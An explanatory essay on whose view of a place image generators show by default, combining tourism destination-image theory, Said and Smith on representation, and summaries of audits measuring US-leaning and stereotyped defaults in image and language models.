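# Whose View of a Place Should Image Generators Show by Default?

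## What a default picture of a place is and where ideas of places come from

An image generator is a computer system that makes a picture from a written request; a text generator answers in words. Both have to fill in details that the request leaves out. Someone who types "a house" hasn't specified its walls, roof, age or country, but the picture has to show a particular house in a particular setting. A generator's default is whatever it shows or says about something the user left unspecified. Defaults about places come partly from engineering and partly from the pictures people had of cities and countries they had never seen, long before computers could draw them. Tourism researchers, sociologists and literary critics have spent about fifty years working out where those pictures come from.

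The request "a street in Lagos" leaves most of the picture unspecified. Lagos is both Nigeria's largest city and a harbour town in southern Portugal. Even in the Nigerian city, the street could run between the office towers of Victoria Island, past the walled houses of Ikoyi, through a market on Lagos Island or among the stilt houses of Makoko, where people get about by canoe. The picture also needs an hour, a decade, weather, a road surface, traffic and a viewpoint, and any people in it need ages, clothes and something to do. Making it look like a photograph is another choice, since the user didn't ask for one. A photographer sent out with the same four words would have to make such choices too, but a popular generator repeats similar choices for a very large number of people. A mild tendency towards, say, unpaved roads can therefore become the picture of Lagos that most of them see.

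An unnamed-place default is the setting a generator supplies when the request names no place, such as the country where it sets "a street". A named-place default is the version of a place it supplies when the request names the place and says nothing else about it. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) built the test requests in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* around this pair. They wrote 280 everyday requests such as "a living room", then made versions for 31 pairings of a language with a country or region, so that the system receives "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They also borrow a distinction from linguistics, in which the category that passes without comment is "unmarked" and the one that needs a label is "marked", as with "nurse" and "male nurse". An unnamed-place default is the unmarked case, and it is easy to miss for a viewer who lives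 in the sort of room shown.

### How a generator arrives at a picture

Most image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. In the most common method, developers add random noise to a picture and train the model to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The trained model can then start from pure noise and a sentence and work step by step towards a picture that fits the sentence. It does this using learned associations between words and visual patterns, not a map of the place. The result for "a street in Lagos" therefore depends first on which pictures had "Lagos" in their captions, while the result for "a street" depends first on the far larger number of pictures whose captions had "street" but no city.

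Engineers choose those pictures in bulk. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a collection of roughly 10 billion image–text pairs, of which about 1.3 billion remained after curation. Its developers found that the web data had too few examples of rare objects, uncommon attributes and under-represented styles, among other things, and added material to fill those gaps. They do not list places among the gaps. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes a similar correction that uses a large taxonomy of concepts to guide the rebalancing of rare ones.

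Many captions no longer come from the people who posted the pictures. *Lens* (2026) used GPT-4.1, a language model that can read images, to write long English captions for some 800 million pictures. We can only infer how this affects the labelling of places, but the likely effect is worrying. Given a picture of an ordinary Lagos side street with no legible sign, a captioning model will probably describe a street with parked cars. If the picture shows the city's yellow minibuses, the model may well write "Lagos". The city's name would then be attached to its recognisable scenes, while its unremarkable ones would be labelled only as streets.

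Later stages of training use fewer, more attractive pictures. *SeFi-Image* (2026) reports using about 650,000 images for fine-tuning and a filter that scores them for aesthetics, composition, subject clarity and political sensitivity. *JoyAI-Image* raises its minimum aesthetic score from 60 to 65 as training advances, and human experts set the quality standards for its last batch of data. Nobody designed these filters with geography in mind, but a traffic jam under a grey sky is less likely to pass them than a beach at sunset, and people photograph some places in good light more often than others.

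Developers then tune the model on human ratings. Usually, people say which of two pictures they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the image model is trained to produce pictures that the second model scores highly. The people who choose may know nothing about the place in the picture. The requests used in this stage also aren't a representative sample of what users type. The filter in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps a training request only if it is in fluent English, contains enough visual detail for a vivid image and does not depend on "niche named-entity knowledge". "A street in Lagos" would probably fail for lack of detail, and a request for a street in a small Nigerian town might also fail because the town is little known. Such a filter is therefore most likely to discard the requests that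 leave the most to the model's default.

Prompt revision closes the gap between a four-word request and a model trained on long descriptions. In this step, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image is made. According to Urman and colleagues, commercial systems from OpenAI and Google do this routinely. Users usually cannot turn it off, and they cannot see the rewritten text on the ordinary web interface, though programmers can see it through the programming interface. Some openly published models also add a standing instruction before the user's words. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) reproduces two of these. SANA1.5's calls for an "Enhanced prompt" with detailed visual descriptions, and Qwen-Image's calls for colour, shape, size, texture, quantity and spatial relationships. Such an instruction leaves a language model to choose the colours and textures of a street the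 user did not describe. Urman and colleagues traced some of the stereotyping in finished pictures to the revision step.

### Where people get their pictures of places

Image generators learn from a great many pictures and sentences that people made for a purpose. Tourism researchers have studied one such purpose, attracting travellers, since the early 1970s. They call their subject destination image, meaning the beliefs, impressions and feelings people hold about a place. Echtner and Ritchie (2003), in *The Meaning and Measurement of Destination Image*, a reprint of a 1991 review, explain that travellers are more likely to consider and choose places with strong, positive images, so promoters wanted to know what images people already had. The research still has a commercial slant. Guerreiro (2023), in *Destination image for tourism Marketing*, reviewed 60 recent articles and found that one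 of several strands of research treated residents as makers of their town's image. Even so, tourism researchers have thought harder than those in any other field about how people come to "know" a place without going there.

In 1972, the tourism planner Clare Gunn distinguished between organic and induced images of a place. An organic image comes from material that wasn't made to attract visitors, such as news reports, school lessons, novels and conversations with friends. It becomes an induced image when brochures, guidebooks and travel agents alter it. Gunn placed both within seven phases of travel: a person accumulates images, modifies them with further information, decides to go, travels, takes part in activities there, returns home and modifies the images again. The image changes in the first, second and last phases. Echtner and Ritchie point out that people can therefore have a firm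 image of a destination they have never visited or seen advertised. They add that this makes places unlike most products. People learn about a brand of soap mainly from its seller, but their idea of a country also draws on its wars, its politics and its poverty or wealth.

The seventh phase should correct a visitor's image of a place, and several studies that Echtner and Ritchie cite do find that visitors come home with more realistic and more complex images. But *Understanding and Measuring Tourist Destination Images* (Jenkins, 1999) describes two cases in which the correction seems weak. On Menorca, holidaymakers staying in two newly built resorts that the brochures called "traditional" tended to expect a traditional town or village, including those who had been before. At the Great Barrier Reef, Jenkins asked people who had visited the reef to pick, from seven pictures, the one that best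 matched their own image of it. They most often chose the aerial view from the brochures, although most of them had experienced the reef from a boat or from the water, with coral close by.

In 1993 the tourism researcher William Gartner expanded Gunn's two coarse categories into a range of eight "image formation agents", from messages the promoter controls completely to the traveller's own visit. Every agent except the visit probably has a counterpart among the web pages that training pictures come from, and the right-hand column of the table gives examples.

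| Agent | What reaches the audience | Likely counterpart on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Overt induced I | Conventional advertising | Tourist-board campaigns |
| Overt induced II | Information from tour operators | Hotel and package-tour galleries |
| Covert induced I | Someone else's endorsement within an advertisement | A celebrity's sponsored post |
| Covert induced II | Endorsement in an apparently unbiased report | Newspaper travel features |
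| Autonomous | News, documentaries, films, television | Press photographs, film stills |
| Unsolicited organic | What friends and relatives mention unasked | Holiday albums on social media |
| Solicited organic | What friends and relatives reply when asked | Answers on travel forums |
| Organic | The person's own visit | None |

The agents near the top of the range produce the projected image, the picture of a place that promoters and media put out. Audiences form their own perceived image, which can differ from it. Projected images follow genres. Jenkins describes Dilley's 1986 comparison of brochures that 21 countries aimed at North American travellers. More than half of the brochures gave over three-quarters of their space to pictures. Those for "old world" countries, including Britain, India, Japan and Portugal, emphasized history and art. Those for islands showed coast and recreation,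 and a few, such as Jamaica's and Tahiti's, added local people, history and art to suggest the exotic. A model trained on India's brochures would have seen far more of its monuments than of its beaches or offices, though India had plenty of both.

Echtner and Ritchie proposed that the image of a place has three dimensions. The first runs from separate attributes to the overall impression. The second runs from functional characteristics, which people can see or measure, to psychological ones, such as friendliness or mood. In their example of Nepal, low prices and poor roads are functional attributes, and friendly people are a psychological attribute. A mental picture of mountains and villages is a functional overall impression, and a "mystic" atmosphere is a psychological one. The third dimension runs from traits useful for comparing all destinations, such as climate, to features unique to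 one, such as Mount Everest.

They then found that nearly all researchers who had measured images of places had used rating scales with fixed lists of attributes. Scenery appeared in 13 of 14 such studies and friendliness in 11. These scales cannot record anything their designers left out, and they capture little of a place's overall impression or unique features. The exception was a 1990 study by Reilly, who asked people to describe Montana. Their answers included openness and a big blue sky, which were on none of the lists. Anyone who tests a generator with a checklist (is there a car, is the road paved?) also risks missing whatever is not on it.

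To describe a default, the third dimension has to separate typical features from distinctive ones. A typical feature is common in a place, whether or not it is common elsewhere, and a distinctive feature is much more common there than elsewhere, even if it is rare there. A concrete wall with a metal gate is typical of residential Lagos but would also suit many other cities. Houses on stilts are distinctive of Lagos, though few of its people live in one. The yellow minibus is both typical and distinctive, which makes it tempting to draw. When the same few recognisable features stand for a whole people or place, they form a stereotype. Tourism researchers use the word more mildly. Echtner and Ritchie borrow the term "destination stereotype" from the psychologist Philip Pearce, who means only the mental picture of a place that the public shares, leaving out each person's own variations on it.

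### Visitors who photograph what they have already seen

The sociologist John Urry gave the classic reason to doubt holiday photographs as a corrective to brochures, even though they are numerous and taken by unpaid people who were actually there. In *The Tourist Gaze*, Urry and Larsen (2011) argue that visitors look at places in ways they have learned from images, guidebooks and one another, and that they look above all for what differs from home. In the terms used above, visitors look for the distinctive rather than the typical. Urry and Larsen add that the tourist gaze varies with class, gender, age and period, but that tourists everywhere collect signs. For example, two people kissing in Paris become "timeless romantic Paris", and a small English village becomes the real old England.

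Urry saw this as a circle, in a passage quoted in Larsen's *Geographies of Tourist Photography* (2006). People see photographs of a place in brochures and on television, travel there, find and photograph the same views, and go home to show their own versions as proof of the trip. Those versions then help to form somebody else's organic image. Jenkins (2003) looked for this circle among backpackers in Australia and concluded that the brochure photographs aimed at them and the pictures they took belonged to one "circle of representation", or perhaps a "spiral", that keeps the iconic images of the country in circulation.

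Larsen, who has written with Urry, thinks the circle is too deterministic. At a well-known sight in Denmark he watched people taking photographs, and most of what they did had little to do with copying a view. They knelt, rearranged children, waved their arms to get a laugh and took the picture again. Published images guided where they stood, but the family was often the real subject. The two findings are more compatible than the argument suggests, because a photograph can have an original foreground and a borrowed background. How much is borrowed matters for training data. A million holiday photographs of a city are close to a million copies of its brochure if Urry is right, but if Larsen is right they also contain a good deal else, much of it pictures of the photographers' families.

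Generators add a step to the cycle in which images of a place influence where visitors go and what they photograph. *The Concentrated City* (2025), a study of travel advice for Barcelona, observes that language models draw on both projected and perceived images, and that ChatGPT cannot distinguish between types of source. ChatGPT's answers send visitors to particular places, where they take photographs that end up online.

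### Outsiders, officials and the power to describe

Tourism researchers mostly treat a mistaken image of a place as a marketing problem, but the literary scholar Edward Said (1978), in *Orientalism*, treated it as a question of power. The book opens with a French journalist in Beirut during the civil war of 1975–1976, regretting that the ruined centre had once seemed to belong to the Orient of two French writers, Chateaubriand and Nerval. Said agrees that, for a European, it had. He calls the Orient "almost a European invention", a place of romance and exotic beings, and observes that the visitor mourned this invention while the people who lived there were suffering. Over about two centuries, scholars, novelists and administrators, mainly in Britain and France, built up a stock of statements about the East that each new writer had to take into account. One of Said's examples is the novelist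 Gustave Flaubert's encounter with an Egyptian courtesan, Kuchuk Hanem. Flaubert told his readers in what way she was typically Oriental, and she never spoke for herself. In Said's view, his description prevailed because he was foreign, male and comparatively rich.

Said hedges his argument more carefully than many who cite it. He writes that the East has real cultures and nations, whose lives and customs are greater than anything the West could say about them, and that his book has little to contribute on that subject. He studies whether Western ideas about the East are consistent with one another, regardless of whether they match the real place. He also doesn't think Orientalism is a set of lies that would disappear once somebody told the truth, because institutions, careers and money sustain it. For someone setting a default, his book explains why the largest body of descriptions of a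 place may come from people who had power over it, but it doesn't say what a faithful picture would contain. Applying his argument to Nigeria is an analogy, since his material concerns the Middle East and India, but the mechanism would work anywhere that outsiders publish more about a place than residents do.

Building on Said, Urman and colleagues define flattening as reducing a varied place to a few features that are repeated whatever the subject. They regard it as necessary but not sufficient for stereotyping. If every picture of Lagos, from a wedding to a bus queue, contained a green umbrella, the pictures would flatten the city, but nobody would recognise a stereotype. They also link flattening to erasure, which covers both leaving out a people or place and showing it in only one simplified way.

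*Discourses of heritage*, by the heritage scholar Laurajane Smith (2012), gives a reason to ask which local sources a generator should rely on. Smith calls the dominant professional way of talking about heritage the Authorised Heritage Discourse. It grew out of European debates among architects and archaeologists, and international bodies such as UNESCO have adopted it. It favours things over practices, especially things that are monumental, old and good-looking, and treats their value as inherent, for experts to find and look after and the public to receive. It also presents a flattering national story and puts painful history in a separate category, "dissonant heritage". Heritage that is non-elite, non-Western or specific to a group within the nation is left out, and officials tend to dismiss claims for it as special pleading. An Open University text on Smith's work stresses that this leaves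 ordinary people little to do except look.

Smith argues in *Uses of Heritage* that people make heritage by deciding what to keep and what it means, and that its value is not in the objects themselves. People disagree about these decisions, and the official version does not always prevail. Smith notes that in Australia, Aboriginal communities have challenged it in public. A national register of monuments, compiled by a country's own experts, can therefore be as selective a guide for pictures of a place as a foreign brochure, and the two will often select the same building.

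### Where a generator belongs on Gartner's range

An image generator looks like an autonomous agent, such as a film or a news report, because it reaches a mass audience and a tourist board does not write its output. But it also resembles solicited organic information, because the user asks a question and gets a personal reply. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative Artificial Intelligence Transforms Destination Cultural Narratives*, found some signs of this in interviews with 38 people and a survey of 733 tourists. The personalised and humanlike features of generative AI fostered trust and even attachment, and tourists who felt these were less likely to think that the system was limiting them to a narrow range of information. People feel the same way about a well-travelled friend, but their trust is not evidence that the information is accurate.

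Neither place on the range fits well, because Gartner's agents differ in who is speaking and what the speaker stands to gain, and a generator combines images from many speakers. Its picture of a Lagos street may take its light from an airline advertisement, its traffic from a news agency and its market stall from somebody's holiday album, with no label to show which part came from where. Such labels matter because people judge information by its source. Jenkins reports a 1976 study by Nolan in which American travellers rated their sources of travel information and recognised a bias in promotional material, especially travel brochures. A reader who knows that a picture comes from a brochure can allow for that bias, but someone looking at a generated picture can't tell which parts need the same caution.

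Image generators have no equivalent of the last row of Gartner's range, a person's own visit. A visit can at least sometimes correct a person's image of a place, but a generator has only processed the records of other people's visits. Its developers are also a further agent, for which Gartner had no row. The aesthetic threshold, the political-sensitivity score and the instruction to the rewriting model all shape the picture, though none of them was meant to promote or describe a place. Generators also have to be studied differently from brochures. A brochure is a fixed object that a researcher can collect and count, but a generator makes a new picture each time, so finding its default takes an audit, a systematic test in which researchers send many controlled requests and measure the outputs.

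### Whose view a default could follow

Unless the blend is left to chance, somebody has to decide what it should resemble. They can choose from six views, and each would lead to a different picture of a street in Lagos.

Visitors' Lagos is what travellers notice and photograph, so the yellow minibuses and the big markets would feature heavily. The promoters' version would probably borrow some of that and clean it up, showing a waterfront, a new hotel and good weather. These two views are less independent than they look, for the reasons Urry and Jenkins give. News media go where something has happened, so a street drawn from their archives would more often be flooded, blocked or full of protesters, though each picture could be true of the day it was taken. The state's view overlaps with the promoters' when a ministry pays for the campaign, but it also includes the official heritage that Smith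 describes, with its monuments and its single national story.

Residents know streets that people rarely photograph. They also disagree about how to depict the place where they live. In Lagos, a trader in Makoko and a banker in Ikoyi live very different lives, and some residents would like outsiders to see the city at its best while others would want the potholes shown.

An image generator could draw a place's streets in proportion to how common they are, but someone would first have to choose what to count. The count supplies a reference distribution, the mix of scenes or people against which a generator's outputs are compared. A sample taken by length of road would contain many quiet residential streets and outskirts, while an equally accurate sample taken by where people are at noon would be mostly markets and bus stops. If the request is just "a street", with no city, there are even more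 ways to count. Weighting by population would set about a third of the pictures in India or China, and weighting by the length of the world's roads or by where the users live would give different shares.

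## Testing what appears when no place is named

A generated picture of "a kitchen" doesn't come labeled with a country. To find out where the generator sets it, researchers have to compare it with the kitchens that people in different countries know, or with the pictures the same generator makes when the request names a country. Both comparisons require nouns for things that exist almost everywhere but look different from place to place, such as houses, roads and weddings. The sun is unsuitable because it looks much the same everywhere. Researchers keep the rest of the wording fixed and send each request many times.

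### Asking people whether a picture looks like home

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) ran such a test on DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which newer systems have since replaced. They took ten common nouns from a large set of captions: city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen. Each participant saw eight pictures of each noun, four from each generator. Half came from the request "high definition image of a [noun]", and half from "high definition image of a typical [noun] in [country]", with the participant's own country filled in. The 540 participants, from 27 countries, each rated how well their 80 pictures reflected the houses, roads or weddings in their surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). Trick questions, such as one that showed mangoes and asked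 about apples, screened out people who weren't paying attention.

When the prompt named no country, the average score was 2.39, and only the United States and India scored above 3. The table gives the scores for ten of the countries, averaged over both generators.

| Country | No country named | Country named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
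| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 | 1.17 |
| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 | 1.24 |
| Germany | 2.26 | 3.64 | 1.38 |
| New Zealand | 2.23 | 3.10 | 0.87 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |
| All 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 | 1.10 |

Naming the country raised the score in all 27 countries. The average gain was 1.44 points with DALL·E 2 and 0.75 with Stable Diffusion. Some of that gain may come from the word "typical", which the longer request also added. Nobody rated pictures of "a typical house" with no country, so the two effects can't be separated.

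The difference between a country's two scores is more informative than the scores themselves. People in different countries may use a rating scale differently, and participants said that a picture's realism moderately influenced their scores. Comparing two scores from the same country removes some of these effects. Naming the country raised Americans' scores by only 0.19, so the plain request was already giving them nearly everything the specific one did. A small difference can also mean that naming the country didn't work well. New Zealand's score with its name in the request was the lowest of all 27.

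India's high score is harder to explain. Across all ten nouns, Indians rated the pictures DALL·E 2 made with no place named higher than Americans did (3.44 against 3.24), although its houses seemed to follow a North American default, averaging 3.95 among Americans and Canadians and 2.09 in the other countries. Perhaps the festivals or the dresses looked Indian. Basu and colleagues found that scores rose with a country's population (a correlation of 0.64) but were unrelated to its income per person. They suggest that the training data may contain many pictures from residents of populous countries.

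That finding about income calls for caution because 15 of the 27 countries are European. The researchers tried to recruit in 88 countries, but the platforms that supply paid survey-takers have few members in poorer ones. They got two responses each from Nigeria and Indonesia, and none from Egypt or Vietnam. South Africa was the only African country with enough participants, so the study doesn't show how the default looks to people in Lagos. Each participant also judged the default on only two pictures of each noun from each generator.

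Averages also hide disagreement within a country. Typically, 81% of a country's participants chose the same rating for pictures of flags, compared with 41% for pictures of kitchens.

### Measuring likeness with numbers

Surveys are slow and expensive, so most later tests let a computer judge how alike two pictures are. It does this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a trained model computes from a picture or a piece of text, and items with similar content get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow from a common starting point. For two arrows *u* and *v*, the cosine similarity is

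$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Embedding distance is 1 minus that number.

The distance mixes every kind of likeness the model learned to register, including subject, lighting, style and choice of words, so it isn't enough on its own to tell why two items are close. Two kitchens in the same soft light may be close even if one looks Norwegian and the other Nigerian.

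Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, used this method to test who appears when Stable Diffusion 2.1 is asked for "a front-facing photo of a person". They generated 50 images for that prompt and 50 for each of 135 others that added a gender, a continent or a country. To compare two prompts, they averaged the similarity over all 2,500 pairings of their images. The images of "a person" were most similar to those of people from Europe (0.71) and North America (0.68), while Africa and Asia scored only a little above 0.4. Among countries, the United States scored highest at 0.77 and Papua New Guinea lowest at 0.31. The images of "a person" were also more similar to those of "a man" (0.64) than to those of "a woman" (0.59).

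Defaults turned out to be nested, so a prompt that named a broad region still got a default place within it. "A person from Oceania" resembled an Australian (0.77) far more than a Papua New Guinean (0.31). Australia has more than half of Oceania's people, so a generator that followed population would usually produce an Australian, but it would produce a Papua New Guinean about one time in five. *Uncovering Regional Defaults from Photorealistic Forests* (2024) found the same nesting in landscapes. Geographers used DALL·E 2 to generate forests at several levels of a hierarchy of regions. The default depended on the level and did not necessarily match the regions with the most forest.

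Ghosh and Caliskan also looked for Indigenous people. They describe the images of Australians and New Zealanders as strongly resembling British colonisers of earlier decades. They saw no Indigenous people in the images of Americans, though they call this erasure "less verifiable". A small sample can miss a group by chance. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people make up about 3.8% of Australians, so a generator that matched the population exactly would still leave them out of about one in seven batches of 50 images. It would almost never leave them out of 200 images, the number the researchers generated for each country across their four gender wordings. Even with 200 images, an observer can't reliably tell a person's ancestry from their face.

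The embeddings behind these similarity scores came from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also uses a CLIP model to read requests, so the generator and the measure may share the same flaws. Basu and colleagues had tried CLIP as a substitute for their survey, scoring each picture against the words "typical [noun] in [country]". Given two pictures, it picked the one that residents preferred 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Ghosh and Caliskan compared pictures with pictures instead, and the scores agreed well with their own judgements by eye. Their broad result, that "a person" is shown as a light-skinned Westerner, is therefore fairly safe, but the gap between 0.71 and 0.68 probably means little.

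### Newer generators

The American default persists in newer systems. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2026), Seo, Choi and colleagues tested five openly published generators: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell, HiDream-I1-Dev, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1-Large. They requested pictures of 36 subjects, such as houses, snacks, farmers and brides, for each of six countries and again with no country named. They then used embeddings to group each generator's pictures into clusters of similar images, and scored how closely the mix of clusters for one country matched the mix for another.

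The closest pairing was the United States and no country at all, at 0.892, followed by China and Korea at 0.888 and Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. Leaving the country out therefore changed an American picture about as little as swapping China for Korea changed a Chinese one. The scores probably make every pairing look closer than it is, because Seo and colleagues reduced each embedding to two numbers before sorting, which discards most of the detail.

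The researchers call the default "U.S.-like". But they compared it with only six countries, the United States, China, India, Kenya, Korea and Nigeria, so the test shows only that the United States was the nearest of those. A Canadian or German house might have been nearer. India was often close to the default too, as it had been in the 2023 survey. The result hardly varied between the five generators, even though Chinese companies made three of them, which suggests a developer's home country has little effect on the default.

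The default suggests a time period as well as a place. In all five generators, pictures tended to look modern when the prompt named no country, as they did when it named the United States. Houses, landmarks and religious rituals tended to look traditional for most of the named countries, but often looked modern for the United States and when no country was named.

Training captions are a likely cause of the skew. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to work out which country each caption referred to, for 20 common nouns in three large English-language collections. Of the captions that named a location, 48% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to African countries and 1.8% to South American ones. In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%, so part of the skew comes from collecting captions in English.

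This explanation has a gap, because more than half of the captions, and over 80% of those for kitchens, named no location. Pictures with such captions presumably have the most influence on what a generator produces for "a kitchen", and nobody knows where they come from. They may well be American more often than the rest, if Americans seldom mention where their kitchens are, but this is a guess.

A default can also narrow as generators improve. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI’s Platial Representations in Image Generation*, compared OpenAI's GPT and DALL·E models and found that older ones can be more geographically diverse despite their lower picture quality. The models kept depicting the same prototypical feature, or similar ones. Their measure builds on the Hill number, which ecologists use to count species. If a share *pᵢ* of the pictures shows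 country *i*, the effective number of countries is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Pictures spread evenly over three countries score 3. If 90% show one country and 5% show each of the other two, the score is about 1.5. Liu and colleagues also weight the score by similarity, so two features that look nearly alike count as less than two.

Researchers who test what a generator shows when no place is named can report both the Hill number, which measures how varied the images are, and the nearest country. Both are useful because a generator's default could shift from the United States to Japan without the images becoming any more varied.

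### Whose street does a neutral description describe?

Language models have defaults of this kind too. Because they write many of the captions used to train image generators, a leaning in how they describe a street could carry over into generated images. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for such a leaning with real photographs. They chose 3,000 street scenes from 20 regions of the world and had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each describe every scene eight times, producing 72,000 descriptions. A neutral prompt asked for a brief impression of the scene. Seven others asked for the same thing "as a person with a cultural background from" a region, such as Sub-Saharan Africa. All the descriptions had to be in English, run 55 to 75 words, rely only on what was visible and leave out the exact location.

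For each photograph, the researchers measured the embedding distance between the neutral description and each regional one. The version for Europe and Northern America was closest, averaging 0.134, while the other six averaged 0.174. Those distances correspond to angles of about 30 and 34 degrees between the arrows. The gap is modest, but Europe and Northern America came closest in all three models, and again when the team added three models with downloadable weights.

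The models also scored each scene from 0 to 100 for safety, liveliness, wealth, beauty, boredom and how depressing it looked. The European and North American framing again changed the scores least, and the Sub-Saharan African framing changed them most. Scores for wealth and safety shifted more than scores for beauty.

The distances measure how much a model's description changes when the prompt includes a regional label. They don't show that the models describe streets as a European or an American would, because both descriptions in each comparison come from the same model. A small change could mean that the neutral description already reflects that region's outlook. It could also mean only that "Europe and Northern America" is a vague label that adds little to the description, while "Latin America" triggers a set of associations.

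Oceania's result supports the second explanation. Its framing was 0.180 from the neutral text, tied with Latin America as the furthest of the seven, although most of Oceania's people are Australians and New Zealanders. When the researchers labeled "Australia and New Zealand" separately in the scoring task, that label was among those that changed the scores least. The word "Oceania" probably suggests Pacific islands. But Northern America and Western Europe were still the two closest framings for the written descriptions when the team split the world into 20 regions, so a vague label can't be the whole explanation.

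A better test compares the models with people. Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 photographs and their contributors' descriptions from Geograph, a volunteer project that documents every square kilometre of Great Britain and Ireland. If adopting a British background gave a model a British view, its text should move much closer to the contributors' descriptions. It moved only 0.005 to 0.016 closer, leaving a distance of 0.518 to 0.525, or an angle of about 61 degrees.

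Some of that distance comes from differences in the task rather than in outlook. Geograph's contributors knew where they were standing and could write at any length, while the models had a word limit and instructions not to identify the place. The comparison also lacks a second person's description of the same photograph, which is needed to measure how much people ordinarily disagree, and two neighbours' descriptions might be 0.5 apart as well. Still, the label "British" barely reduced the distance.

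The differences in variety were much larger. Human descriptions were on average 0.734 from the centre of their group, compared with 0.391 to 0.418 for the models' neutral descriptions. People also repeated themselves less, with 68.6% of two-word sequences in their texts being distinct, compared with 33.7% to 39.2% in the models'. Human descriptions were less positive too, averaging 0.387 on a tone scale from −1 to 1, while the models' averages ranged from 0.823 to 0.975.

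Part of this follows from the design, which compared a single model, with its randomness turned off, to many contributors. But a default also replaces many describers with one. Having a model play people from different regions doesn't reproduce the contributors' views. In 19 of 21 combinations of model and region, the model described a region's streets more warmly when playing someone from there than when playing people from elsewhere. In the human texts on England, Scotland and Wales, locals described their region less warmly than outsiders did.

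Tone under the neutral prompt also varied with the street's location, from 0.968 for Australia and New Zealand to 0.798 for Western Africa and 0.772 for the Caribbean. Some of that spread may be fair, because the streets differ. When the researchers adjusted for the visual type of scene, Western Africa's score rose to 0.848. Measuring how much of the remaining gap comes from the models would require people in Lagos to describe the same streets, but the study's only human descriptions come from Britain and Ireland.

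## Testing how people and daily life in a named country are shown

A request for "a Nigerian person" specifies the country but leaves the image generator to choose the person's clothes, age and surroundings. Researchers who test these defaults mostly look at clothing, because it appears in nearly every picture of a person and is easy to count. But they have measured it in very different ways, so their percentages are hard to interpret unless you know what prompts they used, how many pictures they generated and who labelled them.

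### Giving the person something ordinary to do

The best-known early test is *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*, published in October 2023 under Victoria Turk's name by Rest of World, a news outlet that covers technology outside the West. For each of six countries, its journalists used Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to make 100 pictures each of a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food, 3,000 in all. Of the pictures of "a Mexican person", 99 included a sombrero or a similar hat. For "an Indian person", 99 pictures seemed to show a man, usually over 60, and 92 showed a turban or something like one. The Nigerians wore generic head ties, short caps and big jewellery, although the country has more than 300 ethnic groups with their own ways of dressing. About half of Nigerians are Muslim, but very few of the pictures showed anything resembling a hijab.

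In Midjourney's defence, these requests specified only a nationality. Anyone who asks an illustrator for "a Mexican person" presumably wants the person to look Mexican, and a hat is a quick way to show that. The same defence doesn't hold when the request also gives the person something ordinary to do, such as waiting for a bus.

In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) built a much wider test around everyday activities. The version enlarged in 2026 covers 206 nationalities and five activities, none of which calls for national costume. Alsudais sent each request once to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and once to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, producing 2,060 pictures. Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of all the pictures, but in 70.4% of those for nationalities from the Middle East and North Africa, 65.0% for South Asia and 53.3% for low-income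 countries. The rate differed far less between generators than between regions, at 31.1% for DALL-E 3 and 25.7% for Gemini, although Gemini 3 Pro Preview came out about two years later.

Calling 70.4% an exaggeration requires an estimate of how often people in the region wear traditional dress for those activities, which these figures don't provide. Many men in Riyadh or Doha wear a long white robe to the office, so a generator that put every Saudi in jeans would also be wrong.

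Judging the sports scenes depends less on such an estimate. In 15.9% of them, people wore clothing impractical for the activity. That is harder to defend, because people who wear robes to work still change for a run. The label "impractical" still needs some care, since many women play sport in a headscarf and long sleeves.

The choice of activity has a large effect on the result. In the earlier version of the study, Alsudais tested two scenarios with one generator. Most of the pictures for one scenario showed traditional dress, as did a "substantial portion" for the other. The 28.4% is an average over five activities, so another five could give a quite different number.

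Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025), in *Culture in Action*, instead collected 576 activities from 16 countries, many of them tied to a culture, such as dances, religious practices and weddings, and tested six generators on them. Traditional dress may be right for a wedding or a folk dance, so the researchers checked whether the pictures contained the clothing, objects and interactions that belong to the event, and whether they added things that don't. All six generators did better for the five Global North countries than for the eleven in the Global South, and they did best with activities found everywhere, such as concerts and eating.

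The two designs detect different faults, and a generator can have both. For example, it may show a Nepali jogger in festival clothes and also get the clothes wrong in a picture of an actual festival. Participants in India who tested generators for *Going PLACES* (2026) reported incorrect clothes in pictures of Sarhul, a spring festival.

### Changing only the country

To compare countries, an auditor has to keep the rest of the request the same, which is difficult. When Rest of World asked for "an Indian person", at least two of the pictures showed feathered headdresses in a Native American style, because "Indian" has two meanings in English. "A person in India" would have avoided that, but it is a different request because it includes visitors and excludes Indians living in London.

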